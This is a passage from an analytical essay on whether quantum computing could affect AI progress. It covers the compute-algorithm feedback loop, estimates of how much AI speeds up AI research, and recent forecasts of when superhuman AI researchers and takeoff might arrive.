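A one-time gain could still have lasting effects if it set off further gains. More compute gives better models, which help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn give better models. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would make progress accelerate on its own, with no growth in staff or compute. The condition is

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

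They put the first factor at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both seem to triple each year. For the third factor, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by e, about 2.7, raises the score by roughly 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least about 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

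The middle factor is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers reported that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this increase over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since early 2025, when AI did not clearly raise engineers' productivity. That works out to about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, although it was getting stronger.

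With those figures, the product of the three factors is about 0.6. One doubling of effective compute would eventually lead to another 0.6 of a doubling through better algorithms, then 0.36 and so on, approaching a total of about 2.5 doublings, including the first. This feedback would also speed up the progress that developers would have made anyway, so the number of months gained would not rise 2.5-fold.

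If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last. But AI progress would then be accelerating even without quantum computers, and a quantum speedup would only make the acceleration happen sooner. The middle factor seems to rise as models improve, so more compute could also help the product pass 1 sooner.

The November findings suggest that the loop may be closer to the threshold than Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September. The Indian Express reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research as a whole had become twice as productive, the product would be above 1 unless the newer model scored at least five points higher. However, the productivity figures come from interviews and informal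 polls, and research depends on compute for experiments as well as staff productivity.

Compute for experiments could become a bottleneck, which would in principle make quantum speedups more valuable. But much of the recent growth in research compute has gone to running coding models, and nobody has a practical quantum method for that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running these models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also show that speeding up one part of AI development can cause a temporary growth spurt, which fades as the other parts become the limit. This is another example of Amdahl's law, and the same limit would apply to a quantum method that sped up one step of training.

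Better models also speed up AI progress through a slower feedback loop, in which they earn more revenue and that revenue pays for more compute. A quantum computer could strengthen this loop if it made training cheaper, but using one today would make training far more expensive.

### AI timeline forecasts

The best-known forecasts of short timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. At the end of 2025 it expected superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using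 AI for coding. By August the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

The METR assessment then caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. METR's estimates imply that AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. The group's August model had given a speedup that large at most a 4% chance by November.

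Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence behind these forecasts, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic also withheld the analysis of bottlenecks. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who noted that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

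Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts of short timelines rely too heavily on benchmarks. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's earlier measurements had predicted.

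### New hardware in the forecasting models

These forecasts don't depend on quantum computers. The AI Futures Project's model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would require and when developers will have it. Cunningham and colleagues also treat training compute as a single quantity, and they list a separate model of hardware research as future work. In models of this kind, a quantum computer would matter only by replacing conventional operations, and it would replace almost none of those used in training.

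A forecaster who added a quantum speedup to such a model could also count the same progress twice. Training compute has grown four to five times a year partly because developers moved to graphics processors and then to chips designed for AI. Extending that trend already assumes that hardware will keep improving, whatever the source of the improvement. If quantum computers helped to keep the trend going after conventional chips no longer could, they would prevent a delay, but the forecast date would move earlier only if they pushed growth above the trend.

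### Takeoff before quantum computers

If the November forecasts are right, takeoff will start in 2027 or 2028, too early to be affected by large fault-tolerant quantum computers, which companies plan to finish around 2029 at the earliest. Even if takeoff started five years later, it would make little difference, because IBM's 2033 machine could run only a tiny fraction of the operations the known training method needs.

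A quantum hardware researcher who answered the online question *Is research on quantum computing likely to accelerate AGI timelines?* saw two outcomes as about equally likely. Either artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before quantum computers with more than 40 entangled qubits, or quantum computers would bring AGI sooner, but only marginally. IBM has since computed with 70 logical qubits, so of the two, only the second is still possible.

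### Quantum computers before takeoff

Large quantum computers could arrive before superintelligence if AI progress is much slower than the November forecasts suggest. The first large fault-tolerant machines are planned for around 2029, before the 2034 date in the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast of superintelligence. But those machines could not perform nearly enough operations to train a model. A machine that could run the linear-equations method once for 1,000 weights might arrive in about 2045, and even that would be far too small to help a frontier developer.

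The indirect route through better chips is more promising. If quantum computers can simulate materials accurately in the 2030s, and development takes about a decade, as it did for hafnium, new processors could follow in the 2040s. They would affect the date of takeoff only if takeoff had not started by then. Sevilla and Moreno left open whether quantum computing would improve ordinary computers in this way, and Sevilla was also unsure whether it would be the easiest way to improve them.

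A long timeline may also mean that compute is growing slowly. If growth had fallen to 1.5 times a year, chips that doubled the available computing would equal about 20 months of growth, or under six months of overall progress if algorithms still improved threefold each year. This is probably the best case for a quantum effect on timelines, but it depends on a major improvement in chips that nobody has yet traced to a quantum simulation.

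News about encryption could make quantum computers seem closer than they are. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in early December 2026, US security agencies and a group of large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that resists quantum attack. The agencies cited recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. That alone does not show that anyone has built a large quantum computer, since a better attack could also come from new mathematics.

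### AI building quantum computers during takeoff

AI could also build the quantum computers once takeoff has begun. Language models have already found better error-correcting codes and smaller circuits, and superhuman AI researchers would presumably find more. They would have a reason to look for new hardware if they ran short of conventional chips. *From AGI to ASI* points out that AI systems can move to better hardware when it becomes available.

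But a given speedup saves less time when takeoff is faster. If AI progress reached ten times its historical pace, doubling effective compute would save about nine days, and a tenfold increase would save about a month. Building and testing a new type of computer would take much longer unless AI sped up factories and construction as much as it sped up research. Better software could reach existing data centers within days, and better conventional chips would speed up almost all AI work. An AI developer would probably prefer either to quantum hardware.

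The case for quantum computers is stronger if a shortage of compute slows takeoff. Each doubling would then be worth months again, and there would be time to build the machines. They would still need a training algorithm that works on frontier models, which superhuman researchers might find. But the limits on loading and readout would apply to that algorithm too, so it would have to produce a useful model without repeatedly moving all the weights in and out of the quantum computer.
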